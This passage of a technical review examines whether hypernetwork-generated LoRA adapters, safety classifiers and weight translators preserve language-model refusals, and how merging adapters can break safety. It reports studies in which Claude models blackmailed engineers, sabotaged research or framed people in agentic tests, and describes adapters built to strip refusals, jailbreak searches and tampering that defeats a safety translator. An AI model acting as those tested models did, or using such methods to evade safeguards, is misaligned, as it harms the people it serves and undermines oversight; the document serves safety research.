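That error is serious, but it adds nothing to the loss if no training request is harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, it adds about 0.0004 to the average loss, which improvements elsewhere could easily outweigh. Doc-to-LoRA's training data has ten questions for each web page. If one harmful request were added per page, one request in 11 would be harmful, and the same error would add about 0.04. The base model would have to produce one more response per page, which is little extra computation for the protection it might give.

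Existing results conflict on whether a model keeps a behaviour that the training questions don't cover. Doc-to-LoRA's adapter for a harmless sentence damaged answers to unrelated questions, but ordinary distillation of the same sentence did not, so the generator seems to be the cause, not distillation itself. The adapters in Zhong and colleagues' experiments did little such damage. That is encouraging, but those unrelated questions also called for answers rather than refusals, so an adapter that made the model answer everything would do just as well on them.

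### Which alignment training carries over

Adding harmful requests to the training set would help with requests of the same kind, but developers can't include every kind. How many they need to include depends on how well safe behaviour carries over to situations outside the training data. The most detailed evidence comes from ordinary training of whole models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why some of Anthropic's Claude models blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in tests where they acted as agents facing fictional ethical dilemmas.

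Kutasov and colleagues' explanation closely resembles the argument about missing harmful requests. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That was enough when people used models mainly for chat, but it left a gap once models began to act through tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in such gaps a model tends to fall back on what it learned from its original training text, including stories about badly behaved AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, perhaps because it had partly dropped the character it learned in safety training. Customers who give their chatbots names and personalities may create the same problem, so a generator's training data should include harmful requests to assistants with other names.

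The researchers then trained Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15 |
| A set of similar size, with responses that reason about ethics | about 3 |
| About 85 million tokens of such responses | about 1 |
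| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing dilemmas | about 1 |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to improve it | 19 |

Examples of correct behaviour did little by themselves, even when they closely resembled the test. Examples that explained the reasons did much more. In the advice data, the person in the conversation faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without tools. This data matched the result of the largest set of similar dilemmas with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The effect depended heavily on the quality of the responses. Most of the benefit disappeared without the final rewrite, in which Sonnet 4 itself revised each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave.

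Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on situations like the test lowered misbehaviour on the test without improving results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5. A company that trains its generator on a public list of harmful requests and then tests it on similar ones could be misled by the results in the same way.

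More varied training data also helped. In one experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more complicated instructions to ordinary harmful chat requests. The model improved somewhat faster on the agent tests, even though the requests never required the tools. A generator's training data could similarly pair each kind of harmful request with many kinds of customer page, including pages that make the request look legitimate. For example, a request for someone's account details would appear with a bank's page as well as a florist's. The responses should give reasons for refusing that apply to other cases, because an adapter trained on a stock refusal might learn only to repeat it.

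Training on documents can also teach some safe behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results. The model's scores on realistic chat and agent tests did not differ substantially whether it was trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs. The two studies used different models and documents, so a generator's developers can't assume that adding stories about well-behaved AIs will work for them.

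The effect of safety examples may also depend on what the model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they previously trained on documents describing different values. If generators behave similarly, safety data that works for a generator built on one base model could teach something different to a generator built on another. A company that replaces its base model has to train a new generator, and it should repeat the safety measurements too.

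Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful general assessment in December. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is based on experience rather than an experiment, and it is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which include several failures alongside the methods that worked. But it came seven months later from the same company, so those successes evidently didn't settle whether alignment training generalizes well.

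Poor generalisation would be a bigger problem for a generator than for a single model, because safe behaviour has to carry over to new requests and new contexts at the same time. A generator's adapters might still refuse fraud requests for banks and malware requests for software firms, but fail to refuse when a bank's customer asks for malware. If Lindsey is right, a small sample of harmful chat requests is a poor basis for trusting adapters that will run agents, and developers should include the situations they most care about in the training data. They should still leave out some kinds of request and customer, to test whether safe behaviour carries over to them.

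### Moving a safety prompt into the weights

Charakorn and colleagues suggest that safety and alignment prompts are "prime candidates for internalization". They reason that developers write such prompts for particular uses and must keep them in the context window for as long as the model is in service, so moving them into an adapter would save memory and time with every request. This might also improve security. In *LatentSkill*'s test of prompts that try to override an agent's instructions, the agent completed more of its tasks with its skill in an adapter than in the prompt.

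Ordinary training can teach a model to follow an instruction that is no longer in its prompt. Kutasov and colleagues put a longer version of "be transparent and respect human decisions" into the prompt, collected the model's responses, and removed the instruction before training on them. This method, a kind of context distillation, reduced misbehaviour from 15 to about 3 per cent. But the training used tens of millions of tokens of dilemmas in which the instruction mattered. A generator has to achieve the same effect in one pass, and Doc-to-LoRA learned from questions about documents.

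An adapter could enable a model to correctly answer questions about a safety prompt, such as "Which topics are off limits?", without making it refuse to discuss those topics. Kutasov and colleagues worried about a similar failure, in which a model recites the constitution without acting on it. In their models, knowledge of the constitution went together with better behaviour, but the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Developers therefore can't test recall of a safety prompt instead of measuring refusal.

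Before relying on a generated safety adapter, a team would need at least three harmful-response rates for the same requests: h₀ with no safety prompt, h_prompt with the prompt in the context, and h_adapter with the prompt only in the adapter. The share of the prompt's protection that survives is

(h₀ − h_adapter) / (h₀ − h_prompt)

If the rates are 12, 3 and 9 per cent, the adapter keeps a third of the protection. Testing an ordinary adapter distilled from the same prompt would show whether the loss comes from the generator or from moving the prompt into weights at all. The team would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, since an adapter that refuses everything would score well on this formula.

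Small changes to the prompt need their own test. Replacing "never" with "always" in one rule should reverse the model's behaviour on that rule without affecting how it follows the others. Zhong and colleagues' generator often missed a change to a single fact, and missing a similar change to a safety rule would be a serious fault.

Many companies could avoid the problem. If all fifty thousand customers have the same safety rules, developers can distil those rules once by ordinary training and test the model thoroughly before adding anything for individual customers. They need a generator only for rules that differ between customers, for example when a clinic's model may discuss drug doses and a school's may not. For those rules, the three rates must be measured on sets of rules that the generator did not train on.

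## Generating the safety behaviour itself

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes a generator for safety rules that differ between customers. It takes a set of written policies and produces an adapter that should make the model follow them. A second system produces a classifier that blocks harmful requests to a particular model, and a third turns an unsafe adapter into a safer one. All three learned from safety data, which training on an ordinary task loss does not use. It is less clear how well the safety carries over to policies, models and adapters they were not trained on.

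### Policies as switches

Compliance2LoRA has eight safety policies on subjects such as violence, privacy and misinformation, each a short text with an objective and a few rules. Under the privacy policy, for example, the model must refuse to find someone's address. A frozen embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers. Trainable self-attention layers then combine the lists by repeatedly replacing each one with a weighted average of information from all of them. An attention mask can switch a policy off by setting its weight to zero, so its text can't affect the adapter.

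A ninth text, "Benign", allows the model to answer a request that passes all the other rules. The combined list at this text's position summarises the active policies, and a feed-forward network turns it into the matrices A and B for seven types of weight matrix. Unlike Text-to-LoRA, Compliance2LoRA generates one set of these matrices and uses it in every layer. This makes the generator's output 28 times smaller for a model with 28 layers, but it can't treat early and late layers differently.

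The training requests come from Star 41K, a collection of harmful requests labelled by category, so each request has one most relevant policy. The base model responds to each request four times, with different policies in its prompt each time: all of them, all but the most relevant one, only the most relevant one, and none. The base models are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, so the responses also show which policies the model considered.

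In the supervised stage, the adapted model learns to reproduce these responses without any policies in its prompt. The mask switches on the policies that the base model had in its prompt when it wrote the response. This is a form of context distillation in which the generator sees what happens both with and without each policy. A preference stage then arranges the same responses in pairs:

| Policies switched on | Preferred response | Rejected response |
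|---|---|---|
| All | Written with all policies | Written without the relevant one |
| All but the relevant one | Written without the relevant one | Written with all policies |
| Only the relevant one | Written with only the relevant one | Written with no policies |
| None | Written with no policies | Written with only the relevant one |

Switching the relevant policy on or off makes the same two responses swap places. The request stays the same, so the generator can get both cases right only by using the mask.

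Pathmanathan and Huang train on these pairs with direct preference optimization. For a request x and a mask m, its standard loss is

−log σ( β [ log( p(r₊ | x; θ + H(m)) / p_ref(r₊ | x) ) − log( p(r₋ | x; θ + H(m)) / p_ref(r₋ | x) ) ] )

Here r₊ is the preferred response, r₋ is the rejected one, and p_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the one from the end of the supervised stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio of r₊'s probability to r₋'s under the adapted model increases relative to the same ratio under the reference model. β, which is 0.05 here, controls how far training moves the adapted model from the reference model.

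### Safety with a policy on and with it off

Pathmanathan and Huang tested two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on Star 41K requests kept out of training. An automatic judge, Llama 3 Guard, classified each response as safe or unsafe. The table gives the safety rate, which is the share of responses judged safe, with every policy on.

| Method | Safety rate, 1.5B model | Safety rate, 7B model |
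|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.708 | 0.800 |
| Base model with the policies in its prompt | 0.875 | 0.936 |
| Separately trained model | 0.845 | 0.970 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 0.901 | 0.976 |

These figures show roughly how much of a safety prompt's protection an adapter keeps. For the 7B model, the harmful-response rate is 20.0 per cent without policies, 6.4 per cent with them in the prompt and 2.4 per cent with the adapter. The prompt lowers the rate by 13.6 points and the adapter by 17.6, so the adapter gives 129 per cent of the prompt's protection. For the smaller model the figure is 116 per cent. The adapter also cuts average tokens per request from 2,082 to 577. So a generated adapter can do better than the prompt it replaces, at least for policies seen in training and when preference training is added to distillation. Pathmanathan and Huang don't report how often the adapted models refuse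 harmless requests, and over-refusal could account for some of the improvement.

When a policy is off, the model is supposed to stop enforcing it, so Pathmanathan and Huang count a lower safety rate on the corresponding requests as success. After the supervised stage alone, the 7B model still gave safe responses to 90.9 per cent of requests with the relevant policy off, compared with 80.0 per cent for the base model. Switching a policy off didn't return the model to its original behaviour. For subjects such as violence, the safety rate changed little, probably because the base model already refuses those requests without a policy.

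A safety team can't judge such a system by one overall harmful-response rate. It has to sort its test requests by policy and require a low rate only for the policies a customer has switched on. If a policy stays active after a customer switches it off, the customer gets some unwanted refusals. A policy that fails while switched on is a more serious error, because the model may then help someone find a stranger's address.

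The switches are also crude. A clinic might want its model to discuss a patient's records with staff while refusing to reveal home addresses, but both fall under the privacy policy, which can only be on or off.

### Two policies off at once

In training, the mask turned on every policy, all but one, only one, or none. It never turned off exactly two, so Pathmanathan and Huang tested pairs drawn from three policies: misinformation, privacy and sexual content. Another language model read the adapted model's reasoning and counted the responses that explicitly considered each policy. The table gives the count with all policies on, then the count with the pair off.

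| Pair switched off | Model | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and privacy | 1.5B | 173 → 56 | 170 → 82 | 109 → 94 (still on) |
| Misinformation and privacy | 7B | 266 → 61 | 172 → 81 | 97 → 100 (still on) |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 1.5B | 173 → 66 | 170 → 189 (still on) | 109 → 63 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 7B | 266 → 75 | 172 → 183 (still on) | 97 → 62 |
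| Privacy and sexual content | 1.5B | 173 → 138 (still on) | 170 → 74 | 109 → 58 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 7B | 266 → 359 (still on) | 172 → 79 | 97 → 66 |

Pathmanathan and Huang summarise each change as

(count with all policies on − count with the pair off) / count with all policies on

A positive percentage therefore means fewer mentions. It should be high for a policy that is off and close to zero for one that is still on. Mentions of the policies that were off fell by 32 to 77 per cent, so the switches partly worked in combinations that were absent from training.

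The policies that were still on mostly changed little. The main exception was misinformation when privacy and sexual content were off. Mentions of it fell from 173 to 138 for the 1.5B model (20 per cent, with falls counted as positive) and rose from 266 to 359 for the 7B model (−34 per cent). The generator doesn't seem to be the cause, because the same count also changed considerably with the other methods. For example, when the policies were in the 1.5B model's prompt, removing privacy and sexual content raised mentions of misinformation from 135 to 222.

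When the policy that most obviously applies is turned off, a model may still refuse by citing a different one. In one published example, the user asks the model to arrange a meeting for sex. With the sexual-content and privacy policies off, the model still refuses, but cites the policies on harassment and violence. In a second example, the user asks for intimate details of a musician's drug addiction. With all policies on, the model refuses and cites self-harm and adult content instead of privacy. With misinformation and privacy off, it answers with dates that its reasoning had treated as uncertain. Mentions of a policy are therefore a poor substitute for the harmful-response rate, which Pathmanathan and Huang don't report for these pairs.

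This was a test of recombination, since the generator had trained on each of the three policies both on and off, and only the pairing was new. Testing extrapolation would require a policy on a new subject, such as gambling advice. Because the policy texts never change, the generator may have learned to treat each embedding as a label without using the text's meaning. Labels made Fehr and Torr's generator perform worse on new rules. Rewriting one rule to require the opposite would be a simple way to check for this. Fixed texts do help testers by making the number of possible adapters finite.

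A customer who needs a new policy could instead use a classifier that reads the policy as text. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) lists several, including Llama Guard and DynaGuard, and proposes a model that gives responses graded scores based on a written safety configuration. Developers could use such scores to train a generator on many more policies than eight. But a system that reads the policy text won't necessarily handle new policies well. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small safety classifier whose score on a test of policy violations rose from 64.78 to 70.26 after training on policies from the same domain. Its scores on two other safety tests improved only slightly after the same training.

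### A classifier made for each model

Customers may also fine-tune a model themselves, which may weaken its refusals. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged and generates a separate classifier for it. The classifier takes each request and the model's internal activations as input. If it classifies the request as harmful, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

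The generator's context is the fine-tuned model itself. To describe it, the system runs 50 ordinary requests from the model's own field and averages the activations at the last token:

a_l = (a_l(x₁) + … + a_l(x₅₀)) / 50

There is one such average for each layer l, and together they form a "fingerprint" of the model. The generator splits each average into its direction and its length, combines the information across layers, and writes the weights of a small 12-layer network. Each layer k of that network takes the input

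μ_k D a + (1 − μ_k) s

where a is the fine-tuned model's activations at a matching layer, D is a matrix that shrinks them to a quarter of their size, and s is the output of the small network's previous layer. The generator also writes the number μ_k, which sets the balance between the two. At the end, the network produces a score between 0 and 1, and the system refuses any request that scores above 0.5.

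Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on each of 22 ordinary datasets, covering subjects such as mathematics, news and general instructions. They trained a separate classifier for each fine-tuned model, using its ordinary requests and about 7,000 harmful ones from the BeaverTails collection. The generator then learned to produce classifiers with weights and decisions similar to these. In each of three splits, they trained the generator on 18 datasets and held out a different four, making 12 held-out datasets in total. The table gives average harmful-response rates for models fine-tuned on those 12. AdvBench and HEx-PHI are collections of harmful requests that they never used in training.

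| Base model | Test requests | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | With HyperSafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | BeaverTails | 4.0 | 22.4 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | AdvBench | 0.2 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | HEx-PHI | 4.0 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | BeaverTails | 3.6 | 19.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | AdvBench | 0.6 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | HEx-PHI | 4.7 | 30.8 | 0.1 |

With HyperSafe, average rates of harmful answers fell from between 19 and 31 per cent to nearly zero, and no held-out model exceeded 0.7 per cent on any of the three tests. One LLaMA model's rate on AdvBench fell from 85.6 per cent to zero. Its original rate was far higher than the average loss of refusal that Taraghi and colleagues found.

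Across the 12 LLaMA models, average task accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 68.5 per cent. But it fell by 3.5 points for the model that sorts news articles and by 3.4 for one trained on general instructions, presumably because the classifier blocked some harmless requests. In another experiment, Aliev and colleagues removed the part of the loss that uses separate harmless requests. No harmful answers got through, so a team that measured only the harmful-response rate would have preferred the resulting classifier, but average accuracy on four datasets dropped from 61.6 to 48.9 per cent.

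The classifier may not need to be specific to each model. A classifier generated for a LoRA-trained model worked just as well on a model fully fine-tuned on the same data, cutting its harmful-response rate from 14.6 to 0.1 per cent. With only 10 requests in the fingerprint, safety stayed the same but accuracy fell, so the fingerprint seems to help mainly with letting harmless requests through. Aliev and colleagues compare HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a general classifier that missed 6.5 per cent of AdvBench requests, but not with a single side network trained on all 18 models. If a shared network worked equally well, the company could test one classifier thoroughly and do without the generator.

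One experiment comes close to testing extrapolation. The researchers removed all the general-instruction datasets from the generator's training and tested it on the same four held-out models. The harmful-response rate rose from 0.05 to 4.88 per cent, while removing other kinds of data made little difference. The difference may partly reflect how much data they removed, since they took out six of the 18 datasets in this experiment and only two or three in the others. Still, a generator that almost never fails on new models of a familiar kind can fail much more often when its training lacks an important kind of data.

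The tested models all came from two base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every dataset was ordinary, so the tests included no models deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests. They also included no merged models or models with generated adapters. A company could add models from its own generator to the training, but the classifiers would take a lot of storage. Each is 3 to 4 per cent of the size of the base model, or about 240 to 320 million weights for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with a few million for a rank-8 adapter.

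The harmful requests were also simple. Aliev and colleagues didn't test requests disguised to get past refusals, or harmful conversations that develop over several turns. They didn't test harmful requests written in the format of the customer's task either, such as a multiple-choice question about making a poison, although they mention such formats as a reason to build a classifier for each model.

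HyperSafe should also be tested on harmless requests that contain alarming words, because simpler classifiers do badly on them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers on the activations of seven language models. The classifiers were right at least 98 per cent of the time on requests like those in training, but those trained on BeaverTails recognised only 12 to 43 per cent of AdvBench requests as harmful. They also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions such as how to "kill" a Python process. HyperSafe's classifiers clearly did better on AdvBench after training on BeaverTails, but they could still flag harmless questions of this kind, and the ordinary tasks in the accuracy tests probably contain few of them.

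### Repairing a finished adapter

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) use neural weight translation to generate a safer adapter from the weights of an existing one. The method is meant for a developer who downloads an adapter for, say, medical questions and has neither its training data nor any safety data. It is also meant to preserve the adapter's medical knowledge.

To train the translator, the researchers made adapters in pairs from about 80 datasets in eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. One adapter in each pair learned from the dataset alone and the other from the same dataset plus safety examples. If W_u and W_s are their weights, a basic translator T minimises the average of

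‖T(W_u) − W_s‖²

A separate network handles each shape of matrix, and every layer of every adapter provides another training example. The researchers found that a feed-forward translator made large changes, which gave strong safety but lost much of the adapter's expertise. A translator of another design, flow matching, made small changes and had the opposite problem. The final system mixes their outputs for each matrix:

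W_c = (1 − g) T_small(W_u) + g T_large(W_u)

A small network chooses g, a number between 0 and 1, from statistics such as the average and size of the weights.

Arazzi and colleagues tested the system on seven base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, at three levels of difficulty. For new datasets from familiar fields, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from about 70 to about 13 per cent. When they left a whole field out of the translator's training, that share was 0.7 to 6.7 points higher by one judge's count, depending on the base model. The hardest test used 14 adapters that other people had published, some of them made to remove refusals. The share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell only from 49.2 to 34.9 per cent, and two adapters became less safe, by 4 and 6 points.

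The translator therefore had more trouble with adapters from a new author than with adapters for a new field. Published adapters differ in training method, rank and purpose, and five of the 14 came from a different version of the base model. The company's generated adapters would also come from a source the translator hadn't seen. They are also likely to be much more similar to each other than the separately trained adapters it learned from, which could make the translator less reliable.

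The main results are also weaker evidence about restoring refusal than they seem. Arazzi and colleagues used base models, which had little refusal to lose because they had no instruction training, so the translator mostly added refusal rather than restoring it. The reported 90 per cent of knowledge retained measures how closely the repaired adapter's answers resemble the original adapter's, not how many of them are correct.

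The paired adapters also show why it is hard to make a whole collection of adapters safe with one fixed correction. For each field, the researchers calculated the change in BA from the unsafe adapter to its safer twin. These changes were almost unrelated across fields, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). However, the feed-forward translator made adapters from all fields nearly the same (0.909), and it was safer than flow matching for most base models. Many adapters can therefore be made safe by moving them to a similar point, but they lose much of what made them different.

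Methods that correct an adapter by a fixed geometric rule did worse in these tests. *CSULoRA* (2026) describes one that shrinks the parts of an update that seem to reduce safety. Its developers call the method "not a formal guarantee of safe behavior". In Arazzi and colleagues' comparison, it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 54.1 to 43.6 per cent on an instruction-trained base model.

Neural weight translation does not guarantee safe behaviour either. An automatic search for wordings that get past refusals still succeeded on 27.9 per cent of requests after translation, compared with 71.8 per cent before. Someone with a copy of the translator can also design an adapter to defeat it. With one such adapter, the model answered 85.0 per cent of harmful questions after translation, compared with 2.5 per cent for the same adapter without the tampering.

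### What each system met for the first time

| System | Conditioned on | Generates | Held out | Result on what was held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance2LoRA, Pathmanathan and Huang | Which of a fixed set of policies are on | One LoRA shared by all layers | Pairs of switched-off policies | Mentions of those policies fell by 32 to 77 per cent; no harmful-response rate |
| HyperSafe, Aliev and colleagues | A fine-tuned model's activations | A classifier of requests | Models fine-tuned on 12 datasets, four per split | Harmful-response rate below 1 per cent |
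| Neural weight translation, Arazzi and colleagues | An unsafe adapter's weights | A safer adapter | New datasets, whole fields and 14 public adapters | Harmful answers down to about 13 per cent for new datasets and 34.9 per cent for public adapters |

HyperSafe has the best results, but its held-out models came from the same base models and training recipe as those it learned from. Neural weight translation looks weaker partly because it was given a harder test, and it would have looked much more dependable if it had been tested only on new datasets. A comparably hard test for Compliance2LoRA would be a policy on a new subject, written by someone else.

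None of these contexts is a customer's page, a document or a user profile, so the results don't show whether an adapter generated for such a context keeps the base model's refusals. The company could apply HyperSafe or neural weight translation after generating a customer's adapter, but translation can be slow. On one 7-billion-parameter model, it took 565 seconds per adapter. At that rate, one machine would need about 327 days to translate adapters for fifty thousand customers. The feed-forward translator alone would need about two days, but it loses more of each adapter's expertise.

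Repair makes most sense for someone who cannot control how an adapter is made. A company that trains its own generator can include safety examples in that training instead. In Arazzi and colleagues' comparison, adapters trained on safety examples along with their ordinary data gave harmful answers to 2.0 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 10.5 per cent for repaired adapters, and both kept about the same amount of knowledge. However, the adapters trained on safety examples were made by ordinary training, each with its own examples, and a generator would have to produce the same effect for customers not included in its training.

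## What happens when adapters are added or averaged

Adapters that are each safe alone may not be safe together, and the company may want to use several at once, such as one for the customer's page, one for the user's history and one for the safety rules. Doc-to-LoRA already combines adapters by adding up the ones for the chunks of a long document. Studies that combined generated adapters have mostly measured accuracy, so the evidence about safety comes from models and adapters trained in the ordinary way.

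### Adding, averaging and mixing

In a doctoral thesis, Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, defines merging as combining independently trained networks directly through their weights, with little or no further training. If D₁, D₂ and so on are the updates of K adapters, each the product of its own B and A, then the combined update is

D = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_K D_K

Adding adapters sets every coefficient w to 1, and averaging them sets each to 1/K. In routed mixing, a small network (the router) computes the coefficients based on the context or the request.

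It matters that the formula combines the products BA. Averaging the thin matrices separately and then multiplying them gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms belong to neither adapter. Doubling B₁ and halving A₁ leaves the first adapter's own update, B₁A₁, unchanged, but it doubles B₁A₂ and halves B₂A₁. This is why *Don't Retrain, Remix* (Ishmam, Pham-Dinh and Marino, 2026) combines whole updates.

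Averaging two adapters also differs from generating one for a context between theirs. Suppose a context is a single number c, and the generator writes H(c) = c²D for some fixed update D. The adapters for c = 0 and c = 2 average to 2D, but the adapter for c = 1 is D. The two methods agree for every pair of contexts only if the generator's output changes linearly with its input. Real generators contain nonlinear steps, so testing an averaged adapter for safety does not show whether the generated one is safe.

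Ishmam and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified generator that learns to reproduce stored adapters and trains only its last layer. For a new context, it always produces a weighted sum of the stored adapters, but the coefficients can be negative or greater than 1. Unlike an average, this sum may therefore subtract one adapter from another or give an update far larger than any stored adapter.

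### Two illustrations

An invented example shows how two adapters that are safe separately could be unsafe together. The refusal margin here is the model's score for starting a refusal minus its score for starting an answer, so the model refuses when the margin is positive. Suppose the base model's margin on a harmful request is 1.0, and each adapter lowers it by 0.6. With either adapter alone, the margin is 0.4 and the model refuses. If the developers add both adapters and the effects add up, the margin is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the model answers. If they average the adapters instead, the margin would be 0.4 and the model would refuse.

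Averaging can fail too if the effects don't simply add up. In the other example, the developers blend two adapters as (1 − t)D₁ + tD₂, and the margin is

m(t) = 0.3 − 1.6t(1 − t)

The margin is 0.3 at t = 0 and t = 1. It falls to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 at the midpoint and is negative for every t between 0.25 and 0.75. Both original adapters would pass a safety test, although half of the possible blends are unsafe.

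A curve like this is possible because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the effect of an update needn't be proportional to its size. Ishmam and colleagues note that a mixture's loss can be higher than the average loss of its parts for the same reason. Researchers have shown that adapters judged safe individually can be unsafe when used together.

### Interference between document adapters

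*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) is the most detailed study of combined generated adapters. Derehag works at MidBrain, which makes a memory system for AI agents, and wanted to know whether Doc-to-LoRA could move a user's memories out of the prompt. The main test used the published generator for Gemma-2-2B and 1,127 SQuAD questions, each answerable from a single passage. Derehag added that passage's adapter to the adapters of unrelated passages and compared the result with the base model given all the same passages in its prompt. The table gives F1 scores, and normalisation in the last column means dividing each adapter's strength by the square root of the number of documents.

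| Documents | Read in the prompt | Adapters added | Adapters added, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 0.863 | 0.618 | 0.604 |
| 4 | 0.858 | 0.445 | 0.421 |
| 8 | 0.849 | 0.200 | 0.283 |
| 16 | 0.825 | 0.026 | 0.229 |

An added adapter affects every request, whether or not its document is relevant, whereas a model that reads sixteen passages can mostly ignore the fifteen that don't matter. For Qwen3-4B, too, the share of responses containing the right answer fell from 68.3 per cent with one document to zero with sixteen.

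Doc-to-LoRA handled far more chunks in the planted-number experiment, where all but one chunk contained only filler. SQuAD passages, by contrast, are full of names and dates that could answer other questions. Mix-ups happen even with one document. When the adapted model missed a question that the base model could answer from the passage, its answer matched the answer to a different question about the same passage 46 per cent of the time.

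To find where the damage occurs, Derehag let all the adapters act in the early layers and removed the unrelated ones from a chosen layer onwards. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0.

| Unrelated adapters removed from | F1 with 8 documents | F1 with 16 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (never active) | 0.740 | 0.742 |
| Layer 4 | 0.708 | 0.591 |
| Layer 8 | 0.611 | 0.111 |
| Layer 13 | 0.466 | 0.035 |
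| Layer 18 | 0.388 | 0.024 |
| Layer 22 | 0.234 | 0.015 |

The damage builds up gradually through the network with eight documents, but with sixteen, most of it has happened by layer 8. This makes it hard to correct, because the classifiers Derehag trained to pick out the relevant adapter from the model's activations worked best around layers 6 to 10, after the interference had begun. Small networks trained to filter out the irrelevant facts reached an F1 of at most 0.348 with eight documents and 0.251 with sixteen.

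Normalisation recovered only part of the loss and slightly lowered the scores with two and four documents. Dividing by the square root would be the right correction if the updates were equally large and pointed in unrelated directions, since the sum of sixteen would be four times as long as one. Yang and colleagues found that generated adapters for different documents are strongly aligned. If Doc-to-LoRA's adapters are too, the sum could be nearly sixteen times as long, and dividing by four would leave it much too large. But a stronger correction would also weaken the one useful adapter.

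On user memory, a single adapter matched the accuracy of a summary in the prompt, but the summary itself improved accuracy only slightly, so there was little to lose. Derehag gave Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions about 195 simulated users, with relevant past conversations in the prompt. Accuracy was 0.376 without MidBrain's summary of the user, 0.390 with the summary in the prompt, and 0.391 with the summary in a single adapter. The adapter removed only about 14 per cent of the memory tokens, because the past conversations stayed in the prompt.

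When Derehag generated a separate adapter for each entry in the summary and added them, accuracy fell to 0.274, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Normalisation raised it to 0.387. A company that wants to put several texts into a model's weights should therefore try generating one adapter from all of them together before adding separate ones.

Derehag did not test harmful requests. Such a request is usually unrelated to any of the documents, so all of their adapters could interfere. A badly damaged model might give few harmful answers because it can't answer anything well, so a safety team should measure ordinary accuracy alongside the harmful-response rate.

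### Blends that kept what they were meant to keep

Blending has worked much better with some ordinarily trained adapters. In an early example, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, used reinforcement learning to train LoRA adapters for LLaMA-7B, each with a different reward. For news summaries, one reward favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy. The researchers then blended the two adapters and chose the proportions afterwards, without further training. They proposed that for each reward R,

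R((1 − t)D₁ + tD₂) ≥ (1 − t)R(D₁) + tR(D₂)

where R(D) is the reward that the model earns with update D. In other words, a blend should do at least as well as the corresponding average of the two rewards. Their language experiments supported this. The blends also came close to models trained on a mixture of the rewards, which need a new training run for every mixture.

If the refusal margin satisfied this inequality, the midpoint in the earlier example could not fall below 0.3. But Rame and colleagues tested rewards for qualities such as good summaries and helpful answers. They also proved the inequality only approximately, in a simplified setting that is most plausible when the weights stay close together. The inequality covers only blends whose coefficients total 1, so it does not apply when a company adds adapters at full strength.

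Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, used blending to restore safety. They trained LoRA adapters on harmless data, then averaged the fine-tuned model with the original one. If θ is the original model and D is the adapter's update, the result is

(1 − λ)θ + λ(θ + D) = θ + λD

For a LoRA adapter, this kind of merging is the same as reducing its strength. After training on medical conversations, LLaMA-3-8B gave harmful responses to 38.9 per cent of the HEx-PHI requests, up from 1.2 per cent before. Merging lowered the rate to 4.1 per cent and left the medical score essentially unchanged, but some categories of harm did not improve.

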